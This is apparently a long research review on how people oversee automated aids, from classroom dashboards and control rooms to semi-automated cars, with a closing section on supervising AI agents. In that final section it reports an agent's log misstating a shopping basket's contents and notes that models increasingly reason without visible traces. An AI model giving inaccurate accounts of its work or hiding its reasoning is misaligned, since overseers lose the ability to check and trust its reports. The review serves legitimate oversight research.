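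Every statement in this study described something going well, so a "hit" was a correct judgement that things were going well. A "false alarm" was the same judgement when they were not, which for a teacher looking for problems is a miss. The teachers leaned towards answering "true", so they tended to overlook problems. Without a dashboard, half of their answers were wrong, but they were still fairly confident.

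#### Workload

Workload was lowest with alerts and advice. The clearest changes were that teachers felt more successful and less frustrated. Mental demand also fell, but not significantly. In the fractions experiment, mental effort also did not differ significantly when teachers could take their time.

Only a third of the teachers with alerts and advice intervened in their groups, so their workload may have dropped partly because they taught less. The reported p-values are also hard to reconcile, because the test across all three conditions only just reached significance (p = .046), while the comparison between no dashboard and the third version has a p of .000003.

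#### Interventions

Mirroring seems to have prompted teachers to act. One teacher saw inactivity and puzzling word clouds, stopped the class and asked the students what the goal of their task was. In the 2015 experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, displays also made participants more active but did not help them find more of the problem groups.

Kasepalu and colleagues expected alerts and advice to increase the kind of help that teaches groups to manage their own collaboration. Three of the 12 teachers with advice gave such help, about the same share as with mirroring alone (5 of 19). Most other interventions were corrections or pointers to the right page. The three conditions' overall intervention rates were not quite significantly different (p = .06), and one more teacher intervening in the advice condition would have raised its rate by eight percentage points.

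Some teachers had reasons for not intervening. Four would have stepped in if the alert had persisted. Four found the suggestions useful but wanted time to think about how to use them in a later lesson. One received five alerts about two groups, nodded, took notes and kept reading the students' texts. This teacher later described the dashboard as useful for giving feedback. Advice given during a lesson may therefore have its effect afterwards, when researchers are no longer measuring it.

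More interventions are not necessarily better. The study did not record whether the groups that received help needed it or worked better afterwards, so we cannot conclude that 74% is a better result than 33%.

#### Other weaknesses

The paper sheets make it hard to say what the third condition tested. A researcher who walks up with a note is much harder to ignore than a mark on a screen, and the teacher may feel watched. The sheets also combined an alert with advice, so we cannot separate the effects of the two. Teachers received no explanation of how the software made its predictions, which may have made them cautious.

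Teachers would have had reason to treat the alerts with caution. The software's accuracy was above 77% on each of the three aspects, but most of the training examples fell into the same category, so a program could score well by favouring it. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.50. Some alerts were therefore probably wrong, but nobody reported how many or what teachers did with them.

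The teachers also each taught in more than one condition. Seven taught in all three, 12 in only the no-dashboard and mirroring conditions, and five in only the no-dashboard and alerts-and-advice conditions. Kasepalu and colleagues nevertheless analysed the 55 sets of answers as if they came from 55 different people. This discards the most useful information, which is how each teacher changed between conditions. It also mixes the effect of the display with differences between the teachers, classes and topics in each condition.

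Teachers may also have carried experience from one condition to the next. Three teachers who helped groups manage their collaboration while using the mirroring dashboard had used the advising version first. They may have learned the strategy from the advice, in which case an effect of the advice was counted as a result of the mirroring condition. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, which keeps such effects from always favouring the same one, but with so few teachers the effects can easily fail to balance out.

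### Why the laboratory and classroom results differ

The two main studies appear to contradict each other. The type of display made no significant difference to detection in the fractions experiment, but sensitivity rose sharply in the Estonian classrooms.

The large gain in Estonia came from having a dashboard rather than none. The fractions experiment could not measure that effect, because every teacher had a dashboard and would have had nothing to judge without it. The only comparison the studies share is between mirroring and advice, where the laboratory work found a modest gain in detection and the classroom study found none.

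The remaining difference may come from the questions teachers were asked, since alerts and advice improve scores most when they contain the answer. In the laboratory, teachers had to name one pair, and the exclamation mark pointed to it. In Estonia, they had to say whether all students were contributing and whether all groups would finish in time. A note that one group was weak in "sustaining mutual understanding" does not answer either question.

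The alerts also differed in quality, as those in the laboratory were always right and those in the classroom came from software that could make mistakes. Experience may matter too, because trainees who have never met the children know little that would help them check a dashboard's assessment. A teacher with 16 years' experience may have good reason to doubt it, or may just be more confident.

Acting on a display is harder in a classroom than in the fractions experiment, where a participant could choose a pair with a click. A teacher has to leave one group to help another and must have something useful to say. Teachers also do not always act at the level at which they notice a problem. The physics teachers whom Levy and colleagues interviewed mostly described individual students but preferred to respond to groups or the whole class.

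Kasepalu and colleagues recommend that future classroom studies compare four conditions: no dashboard, mirroring, mirroring with alerts, and mirroring with alerts and advice. This would separate the effect of knowing where to look from the effect of being told what is wrong. The studies should also include some errors in both the alerts and the advice, because none of these experiments measured how teachers respond to such errors.

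## What more automation gains and what it costs when it fails

An advising display does more of the human monitor's work than an alerting display, and an autopilot does more than either. Human factors researchers use the term "degree of automation" for the amount of work a machine takes over. Many expect a higher degree to help people while the machine works properly but leave them worse off when it fails. The classroom experiments did not test what happens after a failure.

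### Ranking aids by how much they do

The ranking uses the four stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers a later stage or does more within a stage. When choosing an action, for example, software might list several options, carry one out unless the person objects, or act without asking. Mirroring, alerting and advising displays rank in that order because each adds something to the one before.

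These rules cannot rank two aids if each does more than the other at a different stage. Suppose one dashboard shows that pair 2 has not learned common denominators but suggests no remedy, while another gives no cause but lists four things the teacher could try. The first does more of the analysis and the second does more of the choosing. Ranking them would require a common scale for analysis and choosing, and nobody has one.

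Real equipment often does not fit a single ranking of automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that had taught pilots a fixed ranking of levels. Several airlines gave it up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, and the combinations cannot be put in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. Researchers can still use the ranking, but only to compare aids that fit it.

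### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues name the expected trade-off after the lumberjack's rule that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Three of them and another colleague had tested for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

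The experiments measured different things, from the time needed to identify a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so the meta-analysis converted their results to ranks. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with unaided work at zero, and separately by how well people performed. Two conditions got different performance ranks only if the difference was statistically significant.

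The statistic Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed. It compares the conditions in pairs. Tau is 1 if the condition with more automation had the better result in every pair, and −1 if it had the worse result in every pair.

Suppose an experiment compares no aid, an aid that names the fault, and an aid that also recommends a repair. People do significantly better with the third than with either of the first two, which do not differ significantly from each other. Two of the three pairs fit the prediction that more automation improves performance, and one is a tie, so tau, corrected for ties, is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. The meta-analysis averaged the tau values across experiments.

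| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after the aid broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the benefit is much better established than the drawbacks. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double them, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, only five found that it fell with more automation, while four found no effect and two found that it rose.

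Scoring by significance also ignores the size of each effect, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. An experiment too small to detect a real loss counts as a zero. The awareness average also combines questionnaires such as SAGAT with omission and commission errors. Some of the apparent loss of awareness may therefore come from people following bad advice, which they can do even after looking at the right evidence.

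### Advice about causes and advice about actions

The meta-analysis also included a separate analysis of six experiments in which the more automated aids went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. The trade-off was steeper in these experiments, with the average tau rising to 0.68 for performance while the aid worked and falling to −0.90 for performance after it broke down.

The proposed explanation is that people maintain a better understanding of the situation when they choose their own actions, much as they remember words they produced themselves better than words they read. If so, a display that names a cause is safer than one that gives an instruction, because the person monitoring the system still has to decide what to do and so stays in practice. Designers worried about breakdowns should leave at least part of that decision to the person.

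The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence for such a boundary than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people whose aid had done more for them performed worse manually after it failed, but commission errors did not differ significantly. Automating the choice of action may therefore make it harder for people to work without the aid but not make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

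Two experiments compared the effects of wrong instructions with those of wrong information. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display with information about the ice, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it.

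Pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. The result for commands fits the earlier argument that a stated cause is easier to check than an instruction, since a pilot can compare the cause with how the aircraft is behaving.

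Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in a simulated military command task, in which 18 people had to decide quickly which of their units should attack which enemy. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others made recommendations. One ranked all the possible choices, another offered the best three and the third named a single choice. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

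At 80% reliability, errors by any of the three recommending aids lowered the accuracy of people's decisions more than errors by the informing aid did. At 60%, errors by both kinds of aid lowered accuracy. The difference between informing and recommending may therefore matter most for aids that people have good reason to trust, which includes most aids that anyone would put into service.

The −0.90 covers only cases where people lost the aid entirely and had to do its work by hand, so it includes neither experiment. The two experiments are separate evidence for the boundary, and better evidence about advice, because a display is more likely to be wrong than to stop working. But both were small, with nine pilots per display in one and 18 participants in the other.

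### The objection from the control room

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any of these findings apply to experts doing complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Two of the four tested military personnel on tasks outside their normal work, one tested air traffic controllers, and one, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers measured how well people took over by hand, and it found no difference between degrees of automation. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of them found a loss.

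These results are weak evidence either way. One of the two military experiments had six participants and the other had three per condition, so both could easily have missed a real effect. The objection is still a fair warning against applying the averages to a power station, where operators have years of training and work in crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts had grown over a series of simulator studies. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists control-room studies of automation going back to 1997. They then tested the trade-off directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic test procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, working by hand in one condition and with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system in each of the others. In each scenario,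 a valve in the plant's pressure relief system stuck open.

Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall. Neither the crews' workload nor their handling of the fault showed the expected effects.

#### What failed in the experiment

The most damaging criticism by Wickens and colleagues is that the valve stuck while the procedure system kept working, so the case didn't test the trade-off. The trade-off concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, and a working aid that does more could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. Jamieson and Skraaning's own earlier paper lists what appears to be the same result under routine performance, which shows how ambiguous the case is.

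Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation safety events to argue that researchers define failure too narrowly. They have a point about accidents, since aircraft software can work exactly as designed and still endanger the aircraft because a faulty sensor gives it wrong data. But in that case the crew receives bad help. A plant fault that leaves the aid working properly does not test how people cope with bad help, however broadly one defines failure.

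#### What the crews knew

The measure of awareness is also questionable. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator could give these ratings largely from general knowledge of the plant. The ratings also came after the scenario had ended, by which time the crew may have worked out what they did not understand when the valve stuck.

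The crews reported more trouble keeping track of the process at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight. Their reports are relevant evidence, but neither self-ratings of awareness nor the questionnaire can settle the matter.

#### Whether eight crews were enough

Only eight crews took part, each working in all four conditions. With so few crews, a comparison of two conditions has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. The lack of a significant effect on fault handling therefore does not show that there was no effect. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so the crews may have been looking for one after the first scenario.

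The gain in awareness, however, was large enough to detect with the same eight crews, so low statistical power cannot explain it. If the questionnaire measured even part of what the operators understood, more automation did not harm that part.

### How both results could be true

The simplest explanation is that the two sides studied different situations. In the experiments behind the trade-off, people had to work without the aid or despite its errors. In the control room, the aid kept working while something else went wrong. More automation could make people perform worse in the first situation and better in the second, and a real plant will sometimes face each.

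What people do with the attention an aid frees may also matter. A crew with no other task can focus on the plant and understand it better. An operator with a second task will probably give the freed attention to that task, and may know less about the automated process when it fails. The meta-analysis does not support this idea, since the trade-off looked much the same whether people had one task or several, but only four of its experiments used a single task.

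Expertise could also protect people, since a licensed operator who loses the aid can fall back on years of practice. But those skills may fade if the aid does the work for long enough, as Bainbridge warned, and a simulator session is too short to show that decline.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving licensed crews a procedure system that sometimes skips a step or reports an open valve as closed. Half the crews would do other work at the same time. The researchers would use SAGAT to ask the crews about the actual state of the plant, and would record how they performed when the system was right and when it was wrong.

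### Drivers who supervise their cars

Studies of partly automated cars provide newer evidence about how people use the attention that automation saves. These cars control both steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared this kind of driving with driving by hand. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

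Overall, the automation did not reduce workload. The average difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. Supervising the car seems to have taken about as much effort as driving it, although the measures disagreed somewhat. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated driving by hand as 0.58 standard deviations more demanding than supervising the automation. Without a side task, their ratings hardly differed.

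Reaction-time tests pointed slightly the other way, with slower responses under automation. Researchers usually take slow responses as a sign of high workload, but Vasta and Biondi note that drivers may also respond slowly because they have too little to do and have stopped paying attention. This ambiguity is a serious weakness because the tests are meant to distinguish high workload from low.

The effect on where drivers looked was much clearer. Their gaze shifted away from the road and towards things unrelated to driving by about half a standard deviation, with no sign of publication bias. Part of the shift was towards the instrument panel, where drivers may be checking what the automation is doing, a sensible part of supervising it. But drivers also looked more at things unrelated to driving, so checking the panel cannot explain the whole shift.

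Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored and look for something to do, which would keep their workload up while their attention to the road falls. This fits the results, but the studies mostly measured workload and gaze separately, so they do not show that both effects occurred in the same drivers. If the explanation is right, an unchanged workload score is weak evidence that a person monitoring automation is still paying attention to it.

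Drivers also did more side tasks, such as using a phone, but the evidence is weaker. The difference was large in three simulator samples (0.76 standard deviations) but small and not significant in seven samples from real roads (0.11). Drivers may be more careful when a crash would be real, or when a researcher is in the car.

Experience with driving automation may make drivers less careful. In two studies, only drivers who were already familiar with such systems did more side tasks with the automation on. In another study, drivers did fewer side tasks when they chose when to use the automation than when researchers told them to use it, so experiments that impose automation may overstate how much it distracts drivers.

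These studies compared one degree of automation with none and measured what drivers did while the system was working. They support the idea that people turn to other things when a machine takes over, but they do not show how much worse those drivers would have coped if they had suddenly needed to intervene.

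## Displays designed to keep people checking

Drivers who supervise their cars look away from the road, and some of Manzey's students accepted a diagnosis without opening the readings that contradicted it. Designers have tried to bring people back to the evidence in four main ways: showing the aid's reasons, holding the advice back until people have thought about the case, putting the evidence next to the alert, and planting test cases among the real ones. (Letting people see the aid fail in training also helps, but it changes the training and leaves the display as it was.)

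### Showing the aid's reasons

A transparent display shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. It is meant to help people interpret problems by letting them judge each piece of advice on the reasoning behind it rather than on the system's general reputation.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks, that compared more and less transparent displays. Nine measured situation awareness. Some of these found that transparency improved it, and the rest found no effect. Workload rose in only two of the 17, in one case probably because people had more text to read. Three experiments in which people responded to a system's proposals found that transparency helped them accept correct proposals and reject wrong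 ones.

This evidence is encouraging but imprecise. The review counts results without pooling effect sizes, the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the task. In one of the few experiments with experts, airline pilots assessed an automated planner's choice of where to divert an aircraft. They checked its plans less when it was more transparent, which suggests that some people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking.

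Where the information appears may also matter. The review covers three control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity mostly beside the component concerned, and licensed operators responded faster and noticed more deviations. In the third, separate displays described the activity of software that ran the whole plant, and operators noticed fewer deviations and verified less. The type of automation also changed, so layout may not fully explain the difference, but a display about the automation can draw attention away from the plant.

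#### When the aid's reliability varies

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, with adjustments for hazards such as thunderstorms. The aid's errors came from leaving out a hazard or miscalculating a hazard's effect. All participants saw the aid's final scores, and half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The aid was fully right on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

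When Plan A was the right choice, people with the fuller display answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people with the plainer display. They were also quicker (13.5 seconds against 18.0) and reported slightly less workload (53 against 58 out of 100). But they didn't reject more of the wrong plans. With the 90% aid, they rejected 65%, compared with 67% for people with the plainer display.

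Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevents people from rejecting good advice but does not stop them from accepting bad advice. The results directly support the second claim, but the first is less certain because a correct answer required people both to choose Plan A and to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the gain from 88% to 94% may come from people who would have accepted the plan anyway and now understood it better, which is a useful but different benefit.

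The figures for wrong advice are also rough. The 90% aid gave faulty information on only 12 missions, and on some of those its plan was right anyway, so each person's rejection rate is based on a few cases.

### Why explanations persuade people

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested explanations with 199 people online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing something else.

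On those questions, people who were immediately shown the AI's suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Participants who were also shown the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues think people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the aid, which seems competent simply because it gives explanations. People then agree with the aid more often, whether its advice is right or wrong, and so are less accurate when the advice is wrong.

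The content of these explanations may have made matters worse. The AI's error was in recognising the food on the plate, but the figures described the replacement, so they could be correct even for an ingredient that nobody needed to replace. A careful participant could have compared the list of recognised ingredients with the photograph and noticed that the rice, say, was missing, but few seem to have done so.

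*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting. Suppose a detector in the plant reports that a pump is failing because its vibration has doubled since Tuesday. The operator can immediately check this against the vibration trend. If the detector reports only that the pump "resembles earlier failures", the operator has a reason to believe it but no quick way to find out whether it is wrong.

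The fuller display in the vehicle experiment only partly met this condition. A missing hazard symbol was easy to notice, but people still had to work out whether correcting the score would make the other vehicle better. That may be why they understood the advice better without rejecting more of it. Trust and confidence did not rise either, so explanations do not always make people more confident.

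### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who interpret a case themselves before seeing advice can weigh the advice against their own interpretation. Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to encourage this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

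| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so people must have found the right ingredient less often when the AI was right, in roughly 67% of those questions compared with 72%. They apparently became better at resisting bad advice but lost some of the benefit of good advice.

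Whether forcing improves accuracy depends on how often the aid is wrong. At these rates, forcing gains about 19 right answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and loses about 5 for every 100 correct ones, so it would lower accuracy with an aid that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Most aids in service are wrong far less often than that. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. The calculation is rough, since nobody tested the loss of 5 for significance.

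The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than having to wait. But an operator who has 200 alerts in a shift would spend 100 minutes on half-minute waits, while a button would add only a click per alert.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing made the system less acceptable to people. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On average, though, people rated the system as significantly more complex with forcing than with immediate explanations, but their other ratings were not significantly worse and they did not find the task harder.

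The benefit depended partly on whether people enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who do, the share of fully correct answers when the advice was wrong, which had to include the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace.

Other tests of answering first are broadly favourable. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes two. In one, people who had answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, a large study by Green and Chen, answering first improved the joint performance of person and AI. Only the second result is clearly an improvement, because people who agree less may be rejecting good advice. A person's first answer also shows researchers whether they changed their mind or held the same view all along.

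*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to plans that an AI proposes for a writing task. According to the paper, too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

All these designs require someone with the skill and time to judge the case unaided. They also do little to prevent omission errors in a plant with 1,000 pumps, because the operator has no reason to assess a pump that has not triggered an alert.

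### Putting the evidence next to the alert

Displays can also encourage checking by making it quicker. If an aid is wrong 6% of the time, an operator makes about 17 checks for each error found, so checking is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than the effort of those checks. At 30 seconds per check, that effort is about 500 seconds of work. If the relevant readings appear beside the alert and a check takes 5 seconds, it drops to about 83 seconds, which can make checking worthwhile even for an operator who is no more conscientious than before.

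Few studies have directly tested displays designed to keep people checking. The students in Manzey's experiments checked a little more thoroughly when checking took less effort. But most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had already opened every reading they needed, so moving the readings closer might not have helped them.

It also matters which evidence a display shows. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave people wrong AI suggestions about tutoring decisions, as labels alone, with written reasoning, or with highlighting in the text. People made more wrong decisions with any of these than with no suggestion, and the highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance. When shown only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision on 66% of questions, and participants recruited online did so on about 76%.

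Highlighting shortens the search for evidence, but if the aid selects the passages, they will tend to support its conclusion. The teachers in Du's experiment gave an essay an even lower mark when a high "AI content" score came with sentences highlighted in red. A more useful display would include data that could contradict the alert, such as showing a pump's flow next to a vibration alert.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a related design in an experiment where 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. Some participants saw the overall advice along with separate advice based on the photographs and on the listed attributes. If the photographs and attributes lead to different advice, the buyer knows to check them, whereas a single combined verdict would hide the conflict.

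The main drawback of these displays is that they take up more space. Designers also have to predict which readings will matter, and operators who are given a few convenient readings may stop looking for others.

### Why people miss rare problems

People who check every case can still miss many of the problems when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) first reported this effect in a laboratory search task, in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in that study missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

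Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice but only 12% of the same cancers when they appeared among many others. The rarity of a particular kind of target makes it easier to miss too. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

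Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were more inclined to answer "no target" when targets were rare than when about half the images had one, a difference of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not differ reliably (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift towards "no target" may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, but it is too large for publication bias to explain all of it.

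Such a shift follows from the formula for the best threshold if both errors are equally bad. People who search for bombs or tumours run into problems because their habits adjust mainly to the base rate, even though a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Feedback after every case makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The same problem probably affects people who check a good aid, since the better the aid, the rarer its mistakes.

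### Planting test cases

An organisation can add artificial threats to the real ones so that people keep expecting problems, which is meant to improve detection. When planted faults are used to measure the miss rate, the same raised expectation can distort the result.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. The only one it counts as a success was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the test in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe's group took 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target. People then missed no more targets in the rare-target images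 than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell images with targets from those without hardly changed.

The method also works on professionals. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested airport staff, who found more banned objects in a set that contained many of them. Hopkin notes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity also rose in that study, but they warn that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

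#### Whether the planted cases must look like the real ones

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets throughout the task instead of grouping them. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted images with feedback raised detection of the real targets about as much as a burst did.

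In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. People had fewer misses in which they never looked at the target, but there was no sign that they inspected more of the image.

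The gains were moderate. In a fourth experiment, detection of the target that appeared in most of the planted images rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The increase for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not significant. Detection of the frequent target improved even without feedback, so expecting to see it seems to matter most.

Becker and colleagues think that planted targets improve sensitivity, since hits rose and false alarms did not. But false alarms stayed below about 2%, which makes a shift in bias hard to detect. Chen and Howe used a harder task and found such a shift. They compared two procedures that took the same effort. In one, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, with enough planted targets to raise the base rate from 4% to 44%. In their second experiment, which used fuzzy discs that looked like tumours,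 planting targets raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same. They advise against a clinical trial. But they compared planting with having a second reader, so their result does not show that planting is useless for someone who already works alone.

#### Planted threats at airports

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn straight away when they have found one. Many European airports also use the results to decide who needs more training.

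The realism of the images therefore matters. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners at the airport found 88% of the projected threats, but they may find a smaller share of real ones if they have learned to look for the flaws.

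Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. But performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of any gain comes from the planted images and how much from the extra training.

Planting cases also takes time. Raising the share of problem cases from *p* to *q* requires (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*) planted problem cases for each real case, with or without a problem. Chen and Howe's increase from 4% to 44% takes 71 planted images per 100 real ones, and an increase from 0.5% to 10% takes about 11. In their first experiment, people also spent longer on images in which they found nothing, 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5.

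An organisation could plant wrong advice in the same way, to keep people alert to an aid's mistakes. It would need to plant many kinds of mistake, because people in Bahner's experiment who had seen an aid miss faults became no better at catching its wrong diagnoses. Even then, planted cases can prepare people only for problems someone has already thought of.

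## Overseeing AI agents and teams of agents

People who supervise AI agents often return to find the work already finished. Suppose someone asks an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets, and the agent returns a figure a few minutes later. The person could check it by looking up every price again, but that would take about as long as doing the task without the agent.

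Developers who use software agents also do most of their checking after the agent has finished. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu report that participants did little monitoring while an agent was running. They did some of their oversight beforehand, when they configured the agent or worked out a plan with it. This preparation can prevent errors, but the developer still has to check whether the agent followed the plan.

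### What the monitor sees

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser, has most of the usual parts of a display for overseeing agents. The user can edit the agent's plan before work starts. During the run, the system describes each action in text and takes screenshots of the browser. It also summarises groups of actions and gives an answer at the end.

This is largely a mirroring display, since the person monitoring has to find any mistake in the trace. The system does show an approval prompt before an action that cannot be undone, such as a payment, but this is an unusual kind of alert because it depends on the type of action. It appears whether or not the tickets in the basket are for the right day.

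The more steps an agent takes, the more chances it has to make an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. This figure is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

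The trace may also be wrong, because the agent writes much of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who added two side dishes to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the person believed it. Traces are also becoming less complete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

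### What a team of agents adds

A person monitoring several agents may have to switch between unrelated tasks. Many of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running while they did something else, but some found it hard to get back into the task when they returned.

Agents in a team also hand work to one another. In Magentic-One, a related Microsoft system, one agent plans the work and gives parts of it to others that browse the web, read files or write code. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that tells another to "set the counter". The second agent may set the wrong counter or the wrong value, and may invent the missing details instead of asking. Small errors like this can grow as messages pass from agent to agent.

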